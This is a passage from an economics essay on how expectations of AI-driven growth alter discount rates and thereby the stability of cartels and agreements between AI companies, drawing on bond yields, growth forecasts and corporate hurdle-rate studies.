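The last term is called precautionary because it reflects the same motive as saving in case times get hard. An extra unit of consumption is worth most if people turn out poorer than expected. With the usual utility function, bad surprises raise its value by more than equally large good surprises lower it, so uncertainty gives the future more weight.

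In ordinary times the term is negligible. With η = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it lowers the discount rate by less than 0.05 points. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 30 percent, the standard deviation is 14 points and the term lowers the rate by 2.2 points, from 25 to 22.8 percent. This matches the value of 0.80 in the table.

The formula is inaccurate over longer periods. If the growth rate is uncertain but permanent, the errors accumulate in one direction, and the precautionary term grows in proportion to the number of years. Over ten years it would subtract 22 percentage points, leaving a yearly rate of 3 percent. That is too low, because even ordinary growth gives 4 percent. The error arises because the formula assumes a normal distribution, which includes some chance of long depressions that the two-outcome example rules out. The correct average rate over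 ten years is 10.8 percent, still less than half the rate for the first year.

A rival who is unsure whether there will be a lasting boom discounts the near future fairly steeply and the distant future more gently, because the further away a payoff is, the more of its value comes from the outcome with the slowest growth.

### Discount factors that keep changing

Some kinds of uncertainty make cooperation harder, as Dal Bó (2007) shows in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*. In his model, N identical firms compete on price. Each period, a new discount factor is drawn at random, independently of earlier ones, and the firms learn it before setting their prices. Collusive prices and profits rise with the level of the discount factor but fall with its volatility.

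To see why, let π(δ) be each firm's profit in a period with discount factor δ, and let δ̄ be the average discount factor. Undercutting gains a firm (N − 1)π(δ) at once and costs it all later collusive profit, so the firms can sustain π(δ) only if

(N − 1)π(δ) ≤ δ/(1 − δ̄) × E[π],

where E[π] is the average profit. Take two firms with an average discount factor of 0.6. If it never changes, they can charge the monopoly price. If it is 0.3 half the time and 0.9 the other half, they can still charge that price in patient periods, but in impatient ones they have to settle for 60 percent of the monopoly profit. The patient periods can't make up for this, because profit cannot exceed the monopoly level however patient the firms are. Average profit falls by a fifth, which in turn weakens the punishment for cheating.

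Moderate swings in the discount factor may do no harm. If it switched at random between 0.5 and 0.7, the two firms could always charge the monopoly price. Larger swings would lower their average profit, and insurance could not make up the loss, because even fairly priced insurance would only spread the lower profit over the periods.

Dal Bó's theorem compares distributions of the discount factor that have the same average, or in which the more volatile one has a lower average. Uncertainty about growth, however, raises the average. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 30 percent, the discount factor is either 0.96 or 0.63 and averages 0.80, while certain growth of 16 percent, the midpoint, would give 0.78. This precautionary effect makes cooperation easier to sustain, but the added volatility makes it harder.

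The assumption that each year's growth is independent of the last matters more. If a coin toss each year decided between 2 and 30 percent growth, four firms could hold the monopoly price even in boom years, because the next year might be ordinary. Ten firms could never collude, because their average discount factor of 0.80 would be below the 0.9 they need. But if a single toss settled growth permanently, ten firms could cooperate until they learned the result. They would have a 50 percent chance of an ordinary future, in which cooperation is worth about 24 years' profit beyond the first year, and that chance would outweigh the gain from cheating now.

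An AI boom would look more like the single toss. Dal Bó warns that his results may not hold when discount factors follow other random processes, so the theorem applies better to interest rates that rise and fall with each piece of AI news than to a lasting change in growth.

### Cooperation that does not depend on the exact discount factor

Rivals may also not know how patient the other side is, and the members of one side may disagree about how patient to be. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies equilibria in which each player's strategy remains optimal at every discount factor above some threshold. David Blackwell introduced the idea for a single decision-maker in 1962. It suits firms and governments because their members can agree that a strategy is best without agreeing on how patient to be, provided that each is patient enough.

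How much cooperation survives this test depends on what the players can observe. If they see each other's actions perfectly, most cooperation survives. The grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma passes easily, since a player only has to know that the discount factor exceeds the threshold. In some other games, punishers must choose at random between actions, and the rewards that keep them indifferent would have to match the exact discount factor.

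That need for exact matching is a bigger problem when the players see only a noisy public signal. In Cavounidis and colleagues' example, the market price has a 90 percent chance of being high if both players cooperate, 80 percent if one cheats and 10 percent if both do, so cheating by one player is hard to detect. Players could do better by occasionally cheating, because the other player's cheating is then much easier to detect from the price. But each would have to be exactly indifferent between cheating and cooperating, which is impossible to arrange without knowing the discount factor precisely.

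If each player instead receives a private signal, and the signals are independent given the players' actions, the only robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent cheating. Two laboratories that rely on their own secret intelligence about each other come close to this case, and an expected boom would make them less certain of each other's patience. Shared inspection reports would therefore expose cheating and also make cooperation less sensitive to beliefs about growth. They would not help if the boom lowered the discount factor below the threshold, because the test covers only high discount factors.

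### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of growth differ much more than forecasts of AI's abilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050.

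Karger and colleagues also described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average. If it happened, their median forecast for growth by 2050 was 3.5 percent, with typical 10th and 90th percentiles of 1 and 7 percent. AI experts expected 5.3 percent. The economists most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity.

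The survey closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has already made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast.

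These are forecasts of capability, and accepting them would change the economists' growth forecasts less than one might expect. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it will arrive. An economist certain of the rapid scenario might still expect growth of 3.5 percent.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Explosive growth would require, among other things, that automation spread quickly through the whole economy, that people keep spending heavily on the goods it makes cheap, and that someone buy all the extra output. They also point out that growth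 of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years.

They have bet that US output per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a jump, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). If those odds are taken as a 20 percent probability, a future dollar would keep at least 80 percent of its normal value. A lasting boom is presumably less likely than a single year of such growth.

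The main theoretical reason for expecting slow acceleration is that production needs many tasks, and the ones machines can't do limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". Suppose output depends on 100 equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes them poor replacements for one another. If machines performed 90 of the tasks in unlimited amounts and the rest stayed as they were, output would rise only tenfold. Automating nine more would raise it another tenfold. Because most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, Jones (2026) expects in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links will delay the large benefits. He adds that they might speed up the dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

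When Jones and Tonetti treat AI as a continuation of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) made similar arguments earlier. It cited evidence that research productivity halves every 13 years and argued that unlimited AI workers would still run into a shortage of consumers. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

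The table converts some of these forecasts into discount factors for a one-year lag and constant stakes, after adjusting for compounding.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey | 2.5% | 0.95 |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 0.93–0.92 |
| AI experts, rapid scenario, by 2050 | 5.3% | 0.92 |
| Dario Amodei, as Moll and Imas report | 10–15% | 0.86–0.80 |
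| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | 30% or more | 0.67 or less |

Under the first three forecasts, even a group of ten firms could keep a price high despite the growth. Under Amodei's, a group of four could still do so, but a group of ten could not. These figures slightly overstate the effect of growth, because total output grows partly through population, while the Ramsey rule uses consumption per person.

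The forecasts that matter for an agreement between AI companies are those of the people who run them, and Moll and Imas observe that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders. Such people may discount future money more steeply than almost anyone else. They are also unusually able to affect when the boom comes. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so an agreement to slow down would delay the boom and help preserve the patience it relies on.

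Uncertainty may slow growth too. The baseline version of Epoch AI's GATE model assumes that a planner foresees the whole path of automation. An optional module makes the planner unsure how much computing power automation will require and lets it learn from results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment in AI, which would make the boom more gradual.

### Who gets richer

Because g is the growth of the actor's own consumption, an actor whose consumption will not grow has no growth discount, however fast the rest of the economy expands.

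Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), an interactive model of the US economy, illustrates how unevenly the gains from AI could be shared. In its extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income barely changes. Capital owners' share of output rises from 40 percent to almost 55 percent. The accompanying technical report, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, places this scenario well beyond the usual estimates of AI's effect on productivity, and some economists who reviewed the model considered it a thought experiment.

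These figures imply that capital income in 2030 would be about 80 percent higher than without AI, which adds about 15 percentage points to its yearly growth over four years. If consumption follows income and would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, owners of capital have a discount rate of 26.5 percent, while workers still have one of 4 percent. With a one-year lag, the discount factors are 0.77 for owners and 0.96 for workers. A union and an employer who expect the same boom could therefore give very different weight to next year's cooperation.

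Some people may expect to become poorer, which makes their growth term negative. In Anthropic's model, the pay of knowledge workers falls by more than 10 percent by 2030 relative to an economy without AI. If a person's consumption falls by 5 percent a year, their discount rate is 1 − 1.5 × 5 = −6.5 percent, so a dollar next year is worth more to them than a dollar now. They have a strong reason to protect any arrangement that will still pay later, unless the boom is also likely to end it.

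Countries could diverge in the same way. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that 54 percent of 94 economists surveyed by the Financial Times expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next ten years. The article also cites International Monetary Fund research finding that economies with more capital, better skills and stronger digital infrastructure adopt AI earlier, so others may fall further behind.

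Cooperation has to be worthwhile for each rival, so one side's low growth expectations don't offset the other's high ones. Suppose one rival expects growth of 2 percent and the other 30, both need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to cooperate, and each would take two years to respond to cheating. Their discount factors are 0.92 and 0.40. The first would keep the agreement but the second would break it, and the first may cheat too if it expects this. The country or company that expects to gain most from AI is therefore the most tempted to cheat, at least where the stake is ordinary money that does not grow with its success.

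Access to financial markets weakens this conclusion. If the boom pushes interest rates to 26.5 percent, a worker with flat pay can save a dollar today and receive $1.30 next year. Saving is worthwhile until the worker's consumption grows as fast as capital owners' consumption, at which point both discount future money at the same rate. A person with no savings cannot make this trade, and neither can a government that wants to save independence or safety for later. Large firms and wealthy investors can, so their discount rate for money is closer to the market rate than to the rate they would use based on their own prospects.

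## What bond markets imply about patience

The interest rate at which large investors save is public. The US Treasury sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) whose payments rise with consumer prices, so a buyer knows how much purchasing power the bond will return. Their yield is a real interest rate, the interest left after inflation. At a real yield of 3 percent, a promise to pay $100 in today's purchasing power one year from now sells for about $97.

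That price shows how the bond's traders value money received a year from now. Investors who can save and borrow freely do so until they all discount future money at the market rate. They then share a one-year discount factor of 0.97, however much they differ in pure time preference (ρ), curvature (η) or expected growth (g).

The real yield, i, can therefore replace ρ + ηg in the effective rate:

k = i + h − γ.

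Anyone judging a cartel or a treaty still has to adjust the bond market's interest rate by adding the risk that the relationship ends (h) and subtracting the growth of its stakes (γ).

Long-term yields are an imperfect measure of patience. They include a term premium, the extra return that investors want for holding a bond whose price may fall before they sell it. People who can't trade freely may also discount quite differently from the investors whose trades set bond prices.

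### Growth and extinction risk

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this link to ask what investors expect from AI. People who expect explosive growth want to spend some of their future wealth now, so they save less or borrow more, and borrowers have to offer higher interest. People who expect AI to kill everyone have just as little reason to save. A yearly extinction risk h adds directly to the Ramsey rate:

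r = ρ + h + ηg.

With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, growth of 30 percent gives a real interest rate of 31 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent with a yearly extinction risk of 10 percent gives a rate of 13 percent. When Chow and colleagues wrote, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

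For rivals who compete over money, it doesn't matter whether growth or danger raises the yield, because both make a future dollar worth less. Since the yield already includes extinction risk, h in the formula for k should cover only other endings. The yield is a poorer guide to stakes such as survival, because growth doesn't make them worth less in the future.

Their longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), shows that the argument holds in several standard models, including some where people can't insure against all their risks and some where new generations replace old ones. Share prices are harder to interpret because a boom would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so prices could move either way.

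Earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues think those studies measured real rates badly, because most subtracted a statistical estimate of expected inflation from an ordinary interest rate. Over short periods, interest rates can also affect growth, since a central bank that raises rates slows the economy.

They instead use inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with data going back as far as 1985. Higher real yields preceded faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Because these periods overlap, the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests. Britain's 37 years of data contain only one full 20-year period and most of a second that doesn't overlap with it.

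A second data set covers 89 countries over 30 years and uses professional forecasters' inflation expectations to calculate real rates. It gives similar results. The June 2026 version of the paper again finds that medium-term real rates are higher in countries where growth, or expected growth, is higher, as Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

### Real yields in 2026

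The ten-year US real yield rose from 1.72 percent on 27 February 2026 (*10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*) to 2.95 percent in early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Much of the increase came late in the year, including a jump from 2.63 to 2.92 percent in ten days of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compares ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS and shows that higher expected inflation explains little of the increase up to September.

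Thirty-year real yields also rose, from an average of 2.58 percent in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) to 3.02 percent on 20 August 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). If the 3.02 percent yield applied to every year, the one-year discount factor would be 0.97. With a ρ of 1 percent, an η of 1.5 and no term premium, that yield would imply consumption growth of about 1.3 percent a year for three decades.

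The next table does the same for the ten-year yield.

| Date in 2026 | Ten-year real yield | Price of $1 due in ten years | Implied growth, η = 1.5 | Implied growth, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 1.72% | $0.84 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 8 June | 2.21% | $0.80 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 November | 2.63% | $0.77 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Early December | 2.95% | $0.74 | 1.3% | 2.0% |

None of these growth rates looks like a boom. The February figures are too low even for an ordinary economy, which suggests that the level of yields is a poor measure of expected growth. Safe bonds have usually paid less than the Ramsey rule predicts, partly because investors accept a lower return for safety. Changes in yields are probably more informative than their level.

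The change since February is fairly large. The ten-year real yield rose by 1.23 percentage points in about nine months. If AI restored all the productivity growth lost since 1950, interest rates would rise by 1.18 points, according to Silicon Continent's *r without g*. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

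Low yields also rule out less than they seem to. A probability p that AI will make money worthless before a bond pays out, through either abundance or extinction, takes only the fraction p off its price, however many years it has to run. Over T years, this adds only

−ln(1 − p)/T

to the yearly yield. A 10 percent chance adds 1.05 percentage points to a ten-year yield and 0.35 points to a thirty-year yield. An investor could therefore take a boom quite seriously and still buy thirty-year bonds at 3 percent.

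The same arithmetic limits how likely investors can think such an outcome is. At a yield of 2.95 percent, a dollar due in ten years costs 74.5 cents. If safe bonds would yield at least 1 percent without any chance of a boom or catastrophe, that dollar would cost at most 90.5 cents. The actual price is 18 percent below that, so investors can't on the whole think there is more than about an 18 percent chance that money will be worthless by 2036. The price has fallen 12 percent since February, as it would have if investors had gone from ruling out such an outcome to giving it a 12 percent chance and nothing else had changed.

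At December's yield, discounting alone poses little threat to cooperation. If the stakes stay constant and there is no risk of the interaction ending, two rivals with a threshold of 0.5 could tolerate a response lag of 23 years, and ten firms keeping a price high could tolerate 3.6 years.

### Whether AI explains the rise

Economists estimate the natural rate, or r*, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. In advanced economies it declined for half a century. In *What next for r∗?*, Rachel (2025) uses a model to estimate the decline at about 5 percentage points and attributes it mainly to changes in the supply of savings. Since 2020, many estimates for the United States have risen by about 1 percentage point. People often attribute the rise to government debt or AI.

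Federal Reserve officials disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Governor Michael Barr has argued that r* would rise because of investment in AI and because households that expect higher wages would save less. Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tests these explanations with four models that estimate r\* daily from bond prices. Each model estimates the average real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the term premium. The paper then adds up the changes in these estimates within three-day windows around 52 pieces of budget news, 26 dates on which leading AI companies released major models, and the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. The table averages the four models' results,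 measured from each model's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

| Days counted | Average change in r* (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 |
| Around budget news | +0.23 |
| Around AI releases | −0.28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 |

In all four models, r* fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. Budget news explains about a fifth of the total rise in r*, which Christensen and Rudebusch think is probably an overestimate because they counted budget events generously. The changes around all three kinds of news add up to a net fall, so the whole rise happened on other days, which they call a puzzle. Because r* seems to have risen in many countries, they suggest looking for a global cause, such as growing barriers to trade and finance.

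Three-day windows could miss much of AI's effect. Investors may learn about AI gradually, from company earnings calls or from using it at work. They might also wait for the Federal Reserve to interpret the news, but then r* should have risen around its meetings, and it fell. The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause, because most of the rise in r* came between 2021 and 2023, and few investors were thinking about AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

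However, this evidence is of little use for understanding 2026, because the data end five months before the February low from which the latest rise began. Government borrowing, AI investment and changing AI forecasts could all have contributed to that rise.

### Yields around model releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper tracks Treasury yields around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025, starting 30 trading days before each release and ending 30 days after. Average yields fell by more than 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields often began to fall before the release, perhaps because outside experts had tried the model early.

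To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and repeated the calculation for each. After correcting for the many maturities tested, they found that random dates produced changes this large about 4 percent of the time in windows of 15 days on each side of a date, and 13 percent of the time in the full windows. The result doesn't depend on any single release, but leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant.

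They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward and showed no significant change around the 13 that pushed it back. Even those 13 may have been mildly encouraging, which could explain why yields didn't rise significantly. The forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

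*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) complicates the pattern. Nearly all the models in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper were closed, so their developers kept them on their own computers. Björkegren studied 24 closed models and 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by roughly 10 around open ones, though the rise is less certain, and the average effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, which weakens the case that yields respond to the pace of progress.

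If closed and open models use similar technology, the opposite movements might reflect who will profit from it. A closed model may mostly enrich its developer's shareholders, while an open one could spread the gains more widely, so that many more people expect to be richer. Björkegren mentions other possible explanations, such as open models leading more firms to borrow to buy their own computing equipment.

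### Why AI news might lower yields

In the simplest model, one typical household owns everything, and lower yields mean it expects slower growth or less danger. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with a curvature of 2, each release would have had to lower either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money loses its value) by 0.098 points. Either change would reduce the discount rate by the same amount, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098.

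Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points less growth or 2.9 points less extreme risk per year. It's hard to see why a run of impressive AI models would persuade investors that growth will be slower. They might have become less worried about extinction, but that can't fully explain the change. Money from ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS would be equally useless after an extinction, so a lower extinction risk should raise both prices in the same proportion, but Andrews and Farboodi find that ordinary long-term bonds rose more.

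The fall in yields might instead reflect the safety of government debt. If AI speeds up growth, tax revenue should rise, making the US government's debts easier to pay. Investors would then accept a lower yield without being any more patient. Andrews and Farboodi find little direct support for this explanation, since the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, and yields on corporate bonds fell too.

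Christensen and Rudebusch's figures suggest that much of the response had nothing to do with expected interest rates. On the days around AI releases, the TIPS yield for the period five to ten years ahead fell by a total of about 63 basis points, but their estimates of r* for the same years fell by only 28 on average. The 63-point figure is imprecise, but taken at face value, it means that more than half of the fall came from changes in what investors charge for risk or for bonds that are hard to sell.

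Another explanation is that the rich save a large part of any gain. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi describe, an AI boom raises share prices and so mainly benefits wealthy households, whose extra savings push interest rates down. This would favor cooperation, because the owners of AI companies would be among the people who place more value on future money.

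Workers' fears could also lower yields. The abstract of a 2026 paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. People who live on wages and don't own shares expect to lose income, so they save as much as they can in safe assets. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

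In that economy, bond yields reflect the patience of worried workers and are almost no guide to the patience of AI companies' owners. A safe dollar next year would be worth nearly a dollar today. But if investors require a 20 percent return on shares, an expected dollar of profit next year with the same risk as those shares would be worth only about 83 cents today. With a discount factor that low, ten firms with a one-year lag could not keep their price high unless their profits were growing. Falling bond yields could therefore accompany weaker cooperation between AI companies.

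New products or greater uncertainty could also keep yields low during a boom, though Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty explains little of the response. They say their data can't settle which explanation is right. Christensen and Rudebusch looked at saving rates and surveys of expected inflation, and found no support there for any of the explanations they considered.

### Data centres and consumption

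AI should also push interest rates up because companies need money to build data centres. The five largest investors spent $200 billion in 2024, and forecasts put their spending near $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). For comparison, total private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion.

Yet investment as a share of the economy has stayed roughly flat since 2018, because housing investment has fallen as data centres have expanded. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, points out that a country with a great new opportunity would normally invest more in total, and the United States so far has not. If housing recovers while the data-centre boom continues, rates could rise much more.

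His colleague Cristina Arellano adds that the natural rate depends more on consumption growth than on output growth. Technology makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption. If the technology sector grew 10 percentage points faster and nothing else changed, output growth would rise by 1.5 points but consumption growth by only 0.7. With a curvature of 1.5, the Ramsey rate would rise by about 1 point, whereas using output growth would give 2.25.

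This gap between output and consumption can't last forever. Companies build data centres because they expect someone to buy what the machines produce, so high investment today suggests that they expect high consumption later. Wachter and Wachter (2026), whose work Andrews and Farboodi summarize, argue that technology companies' capital spending, combined with industry forecasts, implies expectations of high economic growth, though with great uncertainty.

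Both the spending and the modest bond yields could be rational. A company may build a data centre because of the profits it would make if AI transforms the economy, even if that is unlikely. The price of a safe bond depends mostly on the outcomes in which growth is slow, so a 10 percent chance of sustained 30 percent growth raises the ten-year rate only from 4 to 5 percent. The companies may also be more optimistic than the bondholders.

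Heavy investment could raise interest rates in countries that do not share in the boom. As Silicon Continent points out, rates move together when capital flows freely between countries. If AI raised productivity in America but not in Europe, Europeans would face higher rates without the growth. European firms would then have more reason to prefer money now to money later, even though their owners did not expect to be richer.

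### Saving to own a share of AI labour

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Maresca's 2026 paper. In its model, AI replaces all human labour at some unknown date. The income that workers used to earn then goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns on that date relative to everyone else. In the baseline, a household with 10 percent more capital than average gets 10 percent more AI labour.

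Capital therefore earns its ordinary return plus a chance at a larger share of the AI income. Bonds offer no such chance, so borrowers must pay much higher interest to attract lenders. Maresca takes the likely dates of AI's arrival from published forecasts and assumes that productivity growth then jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent. Under these assumptions, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent if wealth has no effect on who controls the AI.

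A rough calculation with his parameters shows why the effect is so large:

1. Labour earns 64 percent of output. With η = 1 and a yearly discount factor of 0.99 for utility, an income that keeps pace with consumption is worth about 100 times its yearly amount. All future labour income is therefore worth about 64 years of output.
2. The capital stock is worth nearly seven years of output, so the income at stake is worth more than nine times the capital with which households compete for it.
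3. If AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving within the year, each dollar of capital brings an expected gain of about 9 cents. A bond has to pay roughly 9 percentage points more than capital to make up for this.

These high rates come from competition for AI income, not from impatience. Households in the model save more than they otherwise would, which lowers the ordinary return on capital. Since they all do this, nobody's share of the AI income grows, and they all consume less in the meantime. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, and AI companies could face a similar problem. If a company expects control of AI to depend on its position when the technology arrives, breaking an agreement to slow down would win it more control. That raises T, the payoff to cheating, whatever the discount rate.

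The bond market shows little sign of such a race. In early December 2026, a two-year Treasury bond yielded 4.86 percent before adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Maresca also assumes that wealth alone will determine who controls AI, which is a strong assumption because governments could tax the gains or share them out.

Maresca says his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. The safe interest rate in that range runs from about zero to 16 percent. Even at 16 percent, a safe dollar due in a year is worth 86 cents today. At that discount factor, four firms that could respond to cheating within a year could still keep their price up, as long as their profits were about as safe as a government bond.

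## How firms discount, and what cartels and experiments show

Managers decide whether a firm keeps an agreement, and an expected AI boom makes them more likely to cheat only if several things happen first. Investors must believe in the boom and push up real interest rates, which by late 2026 had reached only about 3 percent. Higher rates must then raise the firm's cost of capital, the return that its lenders and shareholders require. Finally, managers must raise their hurdle rate, the lowest return at which they will approve a project.

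### From the cost of capital to the hurdle rate

If a firm borrows a share w of its money and pays tax at rate t, its cost of capital is

w(1 − t) × (cost of debt) + (1 − w) × (cost of equity).

The formula includes the factor (1 − t) because firms can deduct interest from their taxable profits. A firm that borrows a quarter of its capital, with a tax rate of 20 percent, debt at 4.75 percent and equity at 10.1 percent, has a cost of capital of 8.5 percent. Growth of 10 percent would raise the Ramsey rate from 4 to 16 percent. If lenders and shareholders both demanded those 12 extra points, the firm's cost of capital would rise by 11.4 points.

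Textbooks tell managers to use the cost of capital as their hurdle rate, so the whole increase should reach their decisions. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, tested whether it does. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls companies held with investors and analysts between 2002 and 2021, and recorded the rates managers mentioned. The data cover about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries. In early 2014, for example, the software firm Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent.

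The average hurdle rate was 15.7 percent, while managers estimated their cost of capital at 8.4 percent on average. Part of the gap arises because many firms leave overhead, such as headquarters costs, out of their project forecasts and set a higher hurdle rate to compensate. Among firms that count all overhead, the average hurdle rate was 11.5 percent.

Firms' hurdle rates adjust slowly to changes in their cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber found that over periods of less than two years, a change in a firm's cost of capital had no effect on its hurdle rate, on average. Over three to four years, hurdle rates rose by 0.25 percentage points for each one-point rise in the cost of capital. The two moved nearly one for one only over periods of more than ten years.

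Firms are slow to change their hurdle rates even when they know their cost of capital has changed. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) finds that about 65 percent of firms revise their estimate of their own cost of capital within one to two years, but only about 15 percent change their hurdle rate. Many managers say that a stable hurdle rate keeps investment decisions prudent and stops executives from building empires. As the cost of capital fell, firms with a lot of market power kept their hurdle rates steady, while firms with little market power lowered theirs more closely in line with it. Successful cartels have market power, so their members may be especially slow to adjust their hurdle rates.

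Keeping an agreement works like an investment. A firm gives up the extra profit from cheating this year, T − R, and in every later year earns R − P more than it would in a price war. If rivals take a year to respond, the firm's yearly return is (R − P)/(T − R), which is also the highest interest rate at which cooperation survives. That rate is 100 percent for two firms, 33 percent for four and 11 percent for ten. Managers state hurdle rates before removing inflation, so with 2 percent inflation, the returns to compare with those rates are about 36 percent for four firms and 13 percent for ten.

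The next table starts from a hurdle of 11.5 percent, since keeping a price high needs little overhead, and applies Gormsen and Huber's estimates to a boom that begins today. (Yearly compounding would make the increases somewhat larger.)

| Time since the boom began | Hurdle at 10% growth | Hurdle at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Under two years | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Three to four years | 14% | 22% |
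| More than ten years | 23% | 51% |

If managers used these hurdle rates to decide whether to cooperate, a boom would not affect cooperation for two years. A group of ten firms would then stop cooperating. A group of four could continue for several more years even at 30 percent growth, and a group of two could continue indefinitely. Slow adjustment of hurdle rates would also protect cartels from the swings in discount factors that weaken collusion in Dal Bó's model.

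The table probably overstates the delay in a real boom. In *Sticky Discount Rates*, Fukui, Gormsen and Huber found that hurdle rates responded slowly even to the largest changes in the cost of capital, but that group included any change above roughly half a percentage point. In their model, slow adjustment costs a firm about 5 percent of its value. Ignoring a rise of 40 percentage points would cost far more, so managers would have good reason to adjust faster. They may also react faster to increases than to the decreases that dominated the years studied. In one survey that Gormsen and Huber cite, 63 percent of firms said higher borrowing costs would affect their investment plans, while 32 percent said lower costs would.

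It is also unclear whether managers apply a hurdle rate when deciding whether to cheat. A board may use one to approve a factory, but a sales director who wants this quarter's bonus may be the one who decides whether to undercut a rival.

### When managers expect a boom and investors do not

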